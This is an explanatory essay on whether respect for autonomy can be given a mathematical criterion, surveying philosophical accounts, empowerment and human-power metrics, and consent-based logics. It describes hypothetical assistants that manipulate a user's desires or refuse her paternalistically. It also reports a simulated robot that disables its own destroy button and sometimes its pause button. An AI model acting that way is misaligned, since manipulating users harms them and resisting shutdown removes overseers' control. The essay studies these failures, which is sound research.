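# Whether respect for human autonomy can be defined mathematically without tests on human subjects

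## What the question asks

A person is autonomous when they govern their own life by their own values and decisions. Medicine, law and political philosophy have long treated respect for autonomy as a basic duty, and in 2019 the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence listed it first among four ethical principles for AI systems. Engineers can already compute several measures of whether a system treats groups of people fairly, but no measure of autonomy is as well established. It is an open question whether one could be defined mathematically, so that researchers could tell whether a system respects people's autonomy without running surveys or trials on them.

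An example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Refusing to order the food would respect the plan that Alice made for a reason, while ordering it would respect what she, as an adult, is asking for now. The assistant could compromise by reminding her of the plan and then doing as she says, but a reminder also influences her choice, and a well-timed one might prevent the order as effectively as a refusal.

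Asking Alice which response she would call respectful does not settle much, because her answer may depend on when she is asked and on what the assistant has already done to her. In a second version of the story, training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, content, and in favour of the influence that led her there. The Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified, but the assistant will pass any check that consists of asking the later Alice.

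### What makes a desire one's own

Autonomy differs from freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says that freedom concerns whether a person can act without obstacles and, on some accounts, whether they have the means, while autonomy concerns the desires and values that move them to act. If the assistant blocked every restaurant's website, Alice would lose freedom. If it manipulated her into craving a burger, every restaurant would still be open to her, but her autonomy might suffer. The encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) also points out that a person can govern herself without any guarantee of more options later.

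Philosophers commonly require two things of a self-governing person, competence and authenticity. Competence means being able to reason, having some self-control, and not systematically deceiving oneself, and most adults have enough of it. Authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug, has the second-order desire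 without the volition. Frankfurt also compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, and can say with some justification that the force driving him is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants his craving to move him. If Alice craves a burger but wishes the craving didn't influence her, she is like the unwilling addict, though her case is milder. If she endorses the craving, then on this account it is hers, wherever it came from. Critics object that her higher-order wish may be no more her own than the craving is.

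John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by its history. He argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that harmony among desires cannot be the test, because thorough conditioning can leave a person with a coherent and integrated set of desires that is entirely someone else's work. He proposes three conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance. The reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In short, a desire is one's own if one would not reject it on learning how it arose. Alice's craving probably passes if she picked it up while walking past a bakery, but may not if it grew out of a month of messages playing down her blood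 pressure.

Christman himself acknowledges problems with this approach in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). He concedes that many irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done in an imagined situation, and that someone can love being able to play the piano while hating how the teacher taught it. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) explains that his later version depends on whether sustained reflection would leave the person alienated from the value, unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their own life.

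The two accounts can give different results in the second version of the Alice story. She endorses her new contentment, which is enough for Frankfurt, but she fails Christman's test if she would reject it on seeing how the assistant produced it. Both accounts depend on what Alice thinks or would think, not on whether burgers are good for her.

### Respect, promotion and welfare

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish directly respecting a person's autonomy from indirectly promoting it. Respect depends on how the system itself works: whether people can meaningfully consent to it, what information and alternatives they get, and how much control they keep over their data. A system promotes or undermines autonomy through its wider effects, such as the ways of living it opens up or closes off. An assistant that overrode Alice tonight to strengthen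 her self-control might promote her autonomy by leaving her better able to run her life next year, but it would not have respected her autonomy tonight.

Alice's welfare is separate from her autonomy. Refusing her the burger may well be good for her heart, but that is a paternalistic reason, and the usual objection to paternalism is that it violates autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren count autonomy as one constituent of well-being, so the two will often rise together, and a formula that measured well-being could be mistaken for a measure of autonomy for quite some time. They also hold that the duty to respect autonomy is weighty but that weightier duties can override it. If the meal contained something that would put Alice in hospital, refusing her might be right even though it failed to respect her autonomy.

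Strictly speaking, they add, an AI system cannot respect anyone, because it has no duties. The people who design and use it have a duty to make it meet norms for how such a system ought to be. Calling a system respectful is shorthand for saying that it meets those norms.

### What a formal criterion takes in and gives out

A formal criterion is a mathematical rule. Applied to a model of a person, a system and their surroundings, it determines whether the system respects the person's autonomy, or gives a number for how far it does.

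Mathematical definitions usually start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in AI research of decisions made step by step, and Carroll and colleagues start there too. In Alice's case, a state, s, is everything about the situation that the model includes, such as the hour, what is in the fridge, and whether her instruction is on record. An action, a, is something the assistant can do, such as ordering the meal, refusing, or reminding her of the plan. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, s′, after each action in a given state. After a refusal, for example, Alice might cook seven times in ten and phone the restaurant herself the other three. A policy is a rule that determines what the assistant does in each state, such as "refuse whenever the instruction is on record". A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores outcomes according to what Alice wants at a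 given time. Designers normally look for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over all the steps. The standard model allows only one reward function, but Alice has one when she gives the instruction and another when she wants the burger.

A criterion can build on the same parts. Suppose an analyst gives each action the score

w × R₁ + (1 − w) × R₂,

where R₁ stands for what Alice wanted when she gave the instruction, R₂ for what she wants now, and w is a number between 0 and 1. The assistant counts as respectful if it takes the action with the higher score. Let refusing be worth 10 by R₁ and 0 by R₂, and let ordering be worth 0 by R₁ and 4 by R₂. Refusing then scores 10w and ordering scores 4(1 − w), so refusing comes out ahead whenever w is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. Nobody will dispute the arithmetic. They may well dispute why one should add the two rewards at all,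 where w comes from, and how anyone knows that a unit of wanting on the first occasion equals a unit on the second.

### What counts as a human-subject study

A human-subject study is any study that gathers ratings, answers or behaviour from people to judge a system. One example is a public survey about what Alice's assistant should do. Another is a randomised trial in which researchers give half of a few hundred dieters an assistant that refuses and the other half one that obeys, and ask them all a month later who was in charge.

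The Common Rule, the United States government's policy on research with people, defines human subjects differently. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research that uses identifiable medical records may therefore involve human subjects even if the researcher never meets them.

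People also leave records by using a system. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They set the users no task. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such records are plentiful, but they show more about what people typed than about what they would endorse. Transcripts often do not show users' values or later actions, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. User ratings do not fill this gap, because among conversations with feedback, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion at a higher rate than the baseline.

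Ordinary use starts to become an experiment when researchers change what people see. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes a 2014 paper on an experiment that changed the emotional mix of posts shown to Facebook users. People who saw less negativity wrote slightly more positive words. The users had agreed only to the site's terms of service, and after an outcry the journal published an expression of concern. A similar experiment on Alice's assistant would be a human-subject study, even if using the assistant felt ordinary to her.

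Armchair judgement needs no data, but it is still human judgement, from far fewer people than a survey would reach, most of them philosophers. For example, some philosophers list processes that they say always destroy autonomy. Christman replies that for any such process he can imagine a person, in a far-fetched enough situation, who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way and who therefore still governs herself. Readers test this argument by asking themselves whether they agree.

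### Three jobs for human studies

The proposal to replace human studies with mathematics conflates three claims, one for each job the studies might do. They might help choose the formula, calibrate the chosen formula by setting its free parameters, or validate it by checking whether its results are right by some outside standard.

Researchers can choose much of a formula by reasoning, without a survey. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to empower people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they design a formula for human power using a "partially axiomatic" approach, which means they lay down principles and look for a measure that fits them. Their measure covers a wide variety of goals that people might have, and it penalises inequality and risk. But the formula still has parameters that someone has to set. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving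 AI* (2026), which develops a similar metric, one parameter governs how far ahead the system looks, and smaller values put more weight on people's near-term power. Developers could set it by asking the people concerned, fitting it to records of ordinary use, or arguing for a particular value. A reader who accepts every principle behind the formula can still disagree about which value to use.

A well-calibrated formula can still be invalid. Suppose researchers interview ten thousand dieters and establish that w, in the formula for Alice, should be 0.4. Refusing then scores 4 and ordering 2.4, so the assistant should refuse. But if the assistant spends a week strengthening her craving until ordering is worth 8 to her by R₂, ordering scores 4.8, and the assistant counts as respectful when it places the order, even though it manipulated her. On Christman's account, this verdict is wrong if Alice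 would reject the craving on learning where it came from. Choosing a different w between zero and one doesn't fix the problem, because the formula has no term for how a desire arose and a strong enough craving always makes ordering score higher.

That fault was found without interviewing anyone, so part of validation can also be done by reasoning alone. *A Fair Objective* does something similar for its own proposal, listing strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the behaviours that might emerge from it. Showing that no faults remain is much harder than finding one by reasoning, and many researchers would turn to people's own reports for that. But Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish a person's sense of autonomy from autonomy itself, and treat that sense as fallible. Someone who shares their view could consistently want studies with dieters to set w while denying that the same dieters'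 ratings show whether the formula is right.

There are five competing views on how much of this work can be done mathematically. The first is that autonomy, or enough of it for practical purposes, lies in a person's options and control over their future, which an analyst can measure without knowing what the person wants. The second uses logic, rights and consent to define a criterion based on whether the system stayed within what Alice was entitled to and had authorised. The third is that a criterion must rest on preferences the person endorses, and that a formula without them measures something else. The fourth is that only studies with people can show whether a system respects autonomy. The fifth is that neither a formula nor an experiment can settle the matter, perhaps because people disagree too deeply about what autonomy is, or perhaps because, as the forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility,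 etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues, the ordinary human distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent.

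## The view that options and control can be measured without knowing what people want

In the formula for Alice, the assistant could change the result by strengthening her craving, because the strength of the craving was an input. A criterion based only on what Alice can do has no such input. If twelve restaurants deliver to her address tonight, a month of messages praising burgers does not change that number. An assistant scored on the number of restaurants gains nothing by changing what she wants, and nobody has to run a survey to find out what that is.

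People who hold this view also think wants are unsuitable for measurement. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham cite arguments that people's goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them. They think it is safer for a machine to work out which actions a person can take and what each would lead to.

Options also seem to matter apart from what anyone does with them. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If it is the only career open to her, she becomes a civil engineer, just as she would if she could choose from a wide range. An economist who values only the outcome must treat the two situations as equal. Foster, like most people, thinks Jill has more freedom when the range is wide.

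He also says that someone can compromise a choice by removing options beforehand, distorting Jill's preferences, or choosing on her behalf. A count of options falls only when options disappear, so an assistant with some other motive, such as a commission from a burger chain, could manipulate Alice without lowering its score.

### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three short axioms leave only one way to rank opportunity sets, which are the sets of options from which a person can choose. They assume that the ranking is consistent, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. In Foster's restatement, the axioms are:

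- Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom.
- A set of two options offers strictly more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order, and so does removing an option that they share.

The only ranking that satisfies all three ranks menus by their number of options. For example, a menu with only a burger ranks equal to a menu with only a salad, so adding soup to both makes {burger, soup} equal to {salad, soup}. A menu with only soup also ranks equal to a menu with only curry, so adding salad to both makes {salad, soup} equal to {salad, curry}. {burger, soup} is therefore equal to {salad, curry}, and similar swaps make all pairs of dishes equal.

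A menu of two options ranks above a menu of one, so {burger, salad} ranks above {burger}. Adding soup to both keeps that order, so {burger, salad, soup} ranks above {burger, soup}. Since all pairs are equal, this menu of three ranks above every pair. The same swaps make all menus of three equal, and the argument repeats for menus of four, five and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu's result requires no human subjects, but a reader still has to accept its axioms. Foster weakens them to see what each contributes. If adding a second option only has to avoid reducing freedom, a ranking that treats all menus as equal also qualifies. If removing an option that two menus share may also change how they rank, the qualifying rankings include counts that stop at a ceiling. With a ceiling of three, a menu of three dishes offers as much freedom as a menu of thirty. All of these rankings ignore what the dishes are,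 which Foster attributes to the axiom that all single-option menus offer equal freedom.

That axiom is easy to doubt, because it ranks a menu with only salad equal to a menu whose only dish would send Alice to hospital. Foster himself speaks of the "profound arbitrariness" of ranking by number. He grants that the complaint has little force if the evaluator knows nothing else about the options, but says that evaluators can usually learn something about the person's preferences. However, dropping the axiom without replacing it leaves only the rule that a menu offers at least as much freedom as any smaller menu it contains. That rule gives no way to compare a menu with only a burger to a menu with salad and soup.

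Near-duplicates distort the count even when every dish is edible. Suppose one delivery app lists the same burger under twelve names and another offers salad and soup. The first app is counted as having twelve options and the second as having two. Foster mentions a proposal by the economist Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert to look at the characteristics of the options instead of their number, so the eleven duplicate burgers would no longer count as extra options. But someone must then decide which characteristics matter. Two burgers that differ only by a trace of peanut are duplicates for most people but not for someone with a peanut allergy.

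Carter (2004), in *Choice, Freedom and Freedom of Choice*, replies that the axioms cause problems because people confuse freedom with freedom of choice, and argues that a person can gain one without the other. If he is right, the twelve listings might add to Alice's freedom without giving her more freedom of choice. The count may well then be a valid measure of something, but a designer would still have to decide which of the two an assistant must protect to respect her autonomy.

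### Measuring control

Pattanaik and Xu assume that people get whatever they pick, as Foster notes in reporting a criticism by the economist Walter Bossert. Real choices misfire. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, allows for this. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

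Here A₁ to Aₙ are the person's next n actions, and Oₙ is what she observes straight after them. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which she might choose her actions. Information theorists call this maximum channel capacity and use it to work out how much a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the person's actions to what she observes after them.

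Suppose Alice has two buttons, and each brings the dish it names nine times in ten and the other button's dish the rest of the time. Her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for buttons that always work. If both buttons always brought salad, it would be zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum do not describe how the agent behaves. Alice's habits and cravings therefore do not affect the result.

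When nothing happens by chance, the formula reduces to a count again, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. For example, Alice stands in the top left corner of a room of four cells, two by two. At each step she can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A locked door leads from the top right cell into a second room of four cells. Looking four steps ahead, she can end up in any of four cells, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a helper opens the door, Alice can end up in any of eight cells, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The helper can do this without knowing whether she wants to leave the room.

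When outcomes depend partly on chance, the maximum is harder to find. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with arbitrary probabilities for the actions, raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the value stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot to do while it is operating, which is one reason later researchers have mostly used approximations.

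### From a measure to an assistant

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces how researchers came to apply the measure to people a machine is meant to help. Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that robots should keep human empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Yuqing Du and colleagues made it part of an assistant's reward in *AvE* (2020), using the spread of final states the person would reach by acting at random instead of computing the capacity itself. Vivek Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), trained neural networks to estimate how strongly a person's actions influence later states, which made the approach practical in larger environments.

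Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant fills in text that a model can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. They trained it on existing text without asking anyone for ratings, but they then tested it on programmers.

In practice, these assistants may lose some of the theoretical protection against manipulation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that Du's and Myers's groups use "effective empowerment", which leaves out the maximum and calculates the mutual information from how the person actually behaves. In a world without chance, someone who is certain to order a burger then scores zero, however many restaurants deliver, because an observer already knows what she will do. An assistant could raise her score by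 making her waver. Only the version with the maximum is unaffected by her habits, but it is harder to compute.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham think that power is the ability to attain goals, and that a measure should therefore mention goals. They avoid asking which goal a person has by including a wide range of goals that she might have. For each one, they calculate the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

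I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, just as with empowerment in a world without chance. The exponent rewards reliability. Take ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes among them, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits.

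They derive this form from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. For example, relabelling the goals or adding one that the person cannot reach must not change the result. Further formulas combine power across people, and then over time and across possible futures, into one long-term score. The robot tends to choose actions that raise the score but does not maximise it, because the formula may have missed something important about power.

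Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid with a simulated human and a robot. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, but the robot did not know this. Every open cell was on its list of possible goals. The robot was rewarded only for the human's power, and opening up new cells raised that power the most. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

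The formula also limits how many options such assistants would offer, which addresses the complaint that they would give people too many. Suppose that k options lead to k different goals and that people sometimes pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham show that power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves her goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and gives her 1.09 bits. A menu of thirty gives her only 0.31 bits, because she would often choose badly. The robot also asks for confirmation before it carries out an order, and for a patient person who makes a mistake one time in ten, it waits for one confirmation.

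But β, like the rest of the model of how people pursue goals, is a fact about people that someone has to estimate. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list of possible goals from language models, whose training reflects statistical data about what people in general want. Alice would not need to be interviewed, but the method would still use data about what people want. Heitzig and Potham also say that their approach needs testing with real human subjects in large, safety-critical settings.

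Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a criterion that needs no total. In a 2020 forum post, he called an AI system non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V(g, on) ≥ V(g, off)

where V is how well people would do if they pursued g with the system switched on or off. The comparison is with an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened to the person had the system done nothing. Twelve listings of one burger cannot make up for a lost salad here, because a gain on one goal never offsets a loss on another.

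This strictness makes the criterion hard to satisfy when the set of goals is large. Opening the door in the grid helps anyone who wants to leave the room but hurts anyone who wants to keep the cat in. If the set contains every conceivable goal, almost any action will fail, and if it contains only sensible goals, someone has to decide which goals are sensible. In other ways the criterion is easy to satisfy. For the goal of eating fast food, an assistant that refuses to order it for Alice still passes, provided she can phone the restaurant as easily as she could before she had an assistant.

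### Control that serves no purpose

Worthless options can inflate empowerment, just as near-duplicates inflate a count of options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this with a simple example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can either make the goals reachable or block them and give her seven switches that control nothing she cares about. With the switches, she can flip one or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the goals are reachable, she can go to any one of the four at any of the three steps, or to none of them, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

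An assistant that maximises her empowerment will therefore give her the switches, and she will attain none of her goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. The proof shows that giving people as much influence as possible does not necessarily protect their ability to get what they want.

Empowerment also gives a scrambled interface the same score as a working one. If an app always brings salad when Alice presses "burger" and a burger when she presses "salad", her choice still determines what arrives, so she has one bit of empowerment, just as she would if the labels were correct. She might learn to press the wrong button on purpose, but the formula doesn't reward the assistant for fixing the labels.

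The switchboard may be unrealistic, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with no worthless outcomes or scrambled controls. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a bound that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The measures tend to rise together, but they often disagree about which situation is better.

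The goal-based formula gives the switchboard no value if no goal on the list concerns the switches, so a person whose real goals are all blocked has no power at all. The difficulty is then choosing the list. In an appendix to *A Fair Objective*, Heitzig and Potham admit that some goals may come in many more variations than others and so distort the result, as the twelve burgers did. They consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But every setting of the seven switches is a state of the world, so the switchboard would become valuable again.

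They also suggest weighting each goal by an estimate of how likely the person is to have it, and updating the estimate as the system learns about her. This would help with both problems, but the measure of control would then depend on knowing what people want. It might also give the system an incentive to encourage wants that are easy to satisfy. Critics argue that even equal weights assume something about people's preferences.

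Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor assistants already in use. From records of past sessions, they would estimate how often users attained the goal they were pursuing and how many of the possible goals a session satisfied, whether or not the user intended them. These two figures give a minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about users' goals. The method requires no experiment, but someone has to label each session with the user's goal. The result alone cannot show that users are doing well, since the outcomes would also reveal something about their goals if an assistant reliably frustrated them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own.

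### How far ahead and in how much detail

Even for the two rooms, the value of opening the door depends on how far ahead one looks.

| Steps ahead | Cells in reach, door shut | Cells in reach, door open | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 bit |

An assistant has no reason to open the door if it looks one step ahead, but it has a good reason if it looks four steps ahead. The definition of empowerment doesn't fix the number of steps, and for a real person the choice might be between this evening and the next thirty years.

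Paternalism can return when a system counts people's options over a long horizon. Heitzig and Potham say that a robot that gives weight to people's future power will give them the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't do so. By the same reasoning, a far-sighted assistant might refuse Alice her burger because a heart attack would take away decades of her options, and that refusal would not respect her autonomy even if it promoted it.

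The same reasoning applies to control over the robot itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Both buttons give the human more options. But a destroyed robot can never help again, so the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter settings. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press it too often or to depend heavily on its help. In one simulation, where the human had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot left the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each step was below about one in eleven.

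Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot does such things only when they increase human power overall, so it is not clear that they are undesirable. This is a weak defence where autonomy is concerned, because a person who has decided to switch off a machine can reasonably object when it overrules her for the sake of her future choices. They also suggest, more promisingly, using the score as a constraint, for instance by forbidding a system to let human power decline while it pursues some other task. This would remove the pressure to keep increasing human power, but the system could still overrule someone to stop the score from falling.

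Which action scores higher also depends on how finely the model describes the house. Suppose the helper can either open the door or clear away furniture, which would add eight cells to Alice's own room. If the model records which cell she is in, and she has enough steps to reach them all, clearing the furniture gives her twelve cells, or 3.58 bits, compared with 3 bits for opening the door. If the model records only which room she is in, clearing the furniture gives her zero bits and opening the door gives her one.

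Researchers can choose the description to fit what matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in its definition of empowerment, which picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, since the agent need not care about every part. This is sensible engineering, but when the agent is a person, setting the sensor means deciding what she cares about, and a designer who gets this wrong cannot detect the mistake from the empowerment score.

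### Other people in the room

Yang and colleagues added a bystander to the earlier setup of a helper and one person. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with boxes that block the way. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The least capable assistant could only push boxes next to it, and the most capable could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained each assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random.

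Nobody had instructed the assistants to harm anyone, but the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others built a narrow passage and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not help the user.

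Part of this evidence favours empowerment. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it, and these disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of the layouts. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze people, with the goal-inferring assistant disempowering the bystander in 96% of layouts and the empowering one in 27%. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowering one had already allowed for them. So knowing more about what the user wanted did not protect the bystander. These results come from tiny grids with simulated people who did not adapt to the assistant, so they are weak evidence of how often assistants would disempower bystanders in an office or a hospital.

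Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally but say there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

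Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power is less even-handed between gains and losses. In its simplest form, it is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum runs over everyone affected. Two people with one bit each give 2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹ = 1, so P is zero. If the assistant takes away the bystander's only bit, the bystander's term alone becomes 1, and P falls below zero however much the user gains. The formula thus protects a person's last choice between two things. Above that minimum it permits trades. When two people each have a large number of options, for example, the assistant can make up for taking one from the bystander by giving two to the user.

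A simple sum and this formula give different trade-offs between one person's options and another's, and either could be defended on grounds of fairness. Neither has a term for whose room it is or whether the bystander agreed to have the assistant in it.

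## The view that logic, rights and consent supply the criterion

People who hold the second view first ask what belongs to whom and who agreed to what. They treat respect as a limit on what one may do to a person, whereas people who measure options and control treat it as a quantity to keep high. A burglar who fits a new door adds to the owner's options, but he has still entered her home without her consent. We can establish this without asking her to rate the visit, though we do need to know that she didn't invite him.

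A limit also works differently from a heavy weight. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns from ethicists' judgements how to weigh a patient's autonomy against her benefit. In one case, violating autonomy scores −2 and a small benefit scores +1, which matches the ethicists' judgement. But suppose a company sends a manager to prison on false testimony to please the media, and ten thousand shareholders each gain a benefit of +1. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should be worth five thousand times more because more people would profit from violating it.

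Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that surveys cannot supply the limit either. Dishonesty is not ethical just because few people are honest, and no other description of what people do or think can show by itself what they ought to do. The paper cites the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. If people in some country valued a minority's lives less, a car built on their answers would reproduce that prejudice. Designers could leave race out of the questions, but they would then be making an ethical choice that did not come from the answers.

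A legislature can stipulate limits, such as a rule that nobody may open Alice's post, and a computer could check some systems against a list of such limits. Several philosophers hope to derive the limits from what it is to act, rather than merely stipulate them.

### From acting for reasons to respecting plans

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), Hooker and Kim begin by distinguishing action from mere behavior. A mosquito's bite, they say, has only a biological explanation. Biology can also explain why a person holds her breath to stop her hiccups, but she has reasons for doing so, and this makes it an action.

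Because actions rest on reasons, every decision has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an action plan. The plan must include all the person's reasons, stated as generally as the person really holds them. An ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss would probably also use it when late to collect his children. His real plan is to use the siren whenever he badly needs to be on time and can get away with it. Without this requirement, people could pass any test with a plan so specific that it hardly ever applies.

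The next premise is that whether a reason is valid does not depend on who has it. If a thief is justified in stealing a watch because he wants it and expects to get away with it, so is everyone else in the same position. But if everyone stole watches for these reasons, shops would lock the watches away, and the thief's reasons would no longer hold because he could not expect to get away with it.

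Now suppose someone adopts a plan that defeats another person's plan. By the same premise, her reasons would justify others in defeating hers. She would be endorsing the defeat of the very plan she has decided on, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction. They conclude that it is unethical to adopt a plan that one cannot rationally deny interferes with another agent's plan. For two people, their formula for a violation is

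□P(C₁ ∧ C₂) ∧ □(A₁ ↪ ¬A₂)

The first person plans to do A₁ for reasons C₁, and the second plans to do A₂ for reasons C₂. P means that something is physically possible, ∧ means "and", and A₁ ↪ ¬A₂ means that the first action interferes with the second. The box, a symbol from modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility), means here that the first person would be irrational to deny what follows it. So she violates the second person's autonomy if she cannot rationally deny either that both sets of reasons could apply at once or that her action would interfere with his.

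Suppose a man plans to cross the road if he wants to catch a bus and no cars are coming. A companion who drags him back violates his autonomy if the road is clear, but not if she does it because of a car he hasn't noticed. In the second case, her reasons include an approaching car and his include the absence of one, so the two sets of reasons cannot both apply, and the first half of the formula is false.

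The same applies to the meal that would put Alice in hospital. Laitinen and Sahlgren would say that a weightier duty overrides respect for her autonomy. On Hooker and Kim's account there is nothing to override, because Alice presumably planned to eat the meal only if it was safe. But an assistant that refuses every burger could similarly claim that she planned to eat only what was good for her heart. If she knows the risk and wants the burger anyway, that claim is false. The formula can't be applied until someone has found out what her plan is.

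### What the formula needs to be told

Sometimes the missing facts are purely physical, so nobody has to be surveyed. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who must brake hard or hit a pedestrian, with another car close behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian, so it violates his autonomy. Braking passes, because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time. But by the same reasoning, an action that would very probably wreck someone's plans also passes if the person acting can rationally believe that it might not.

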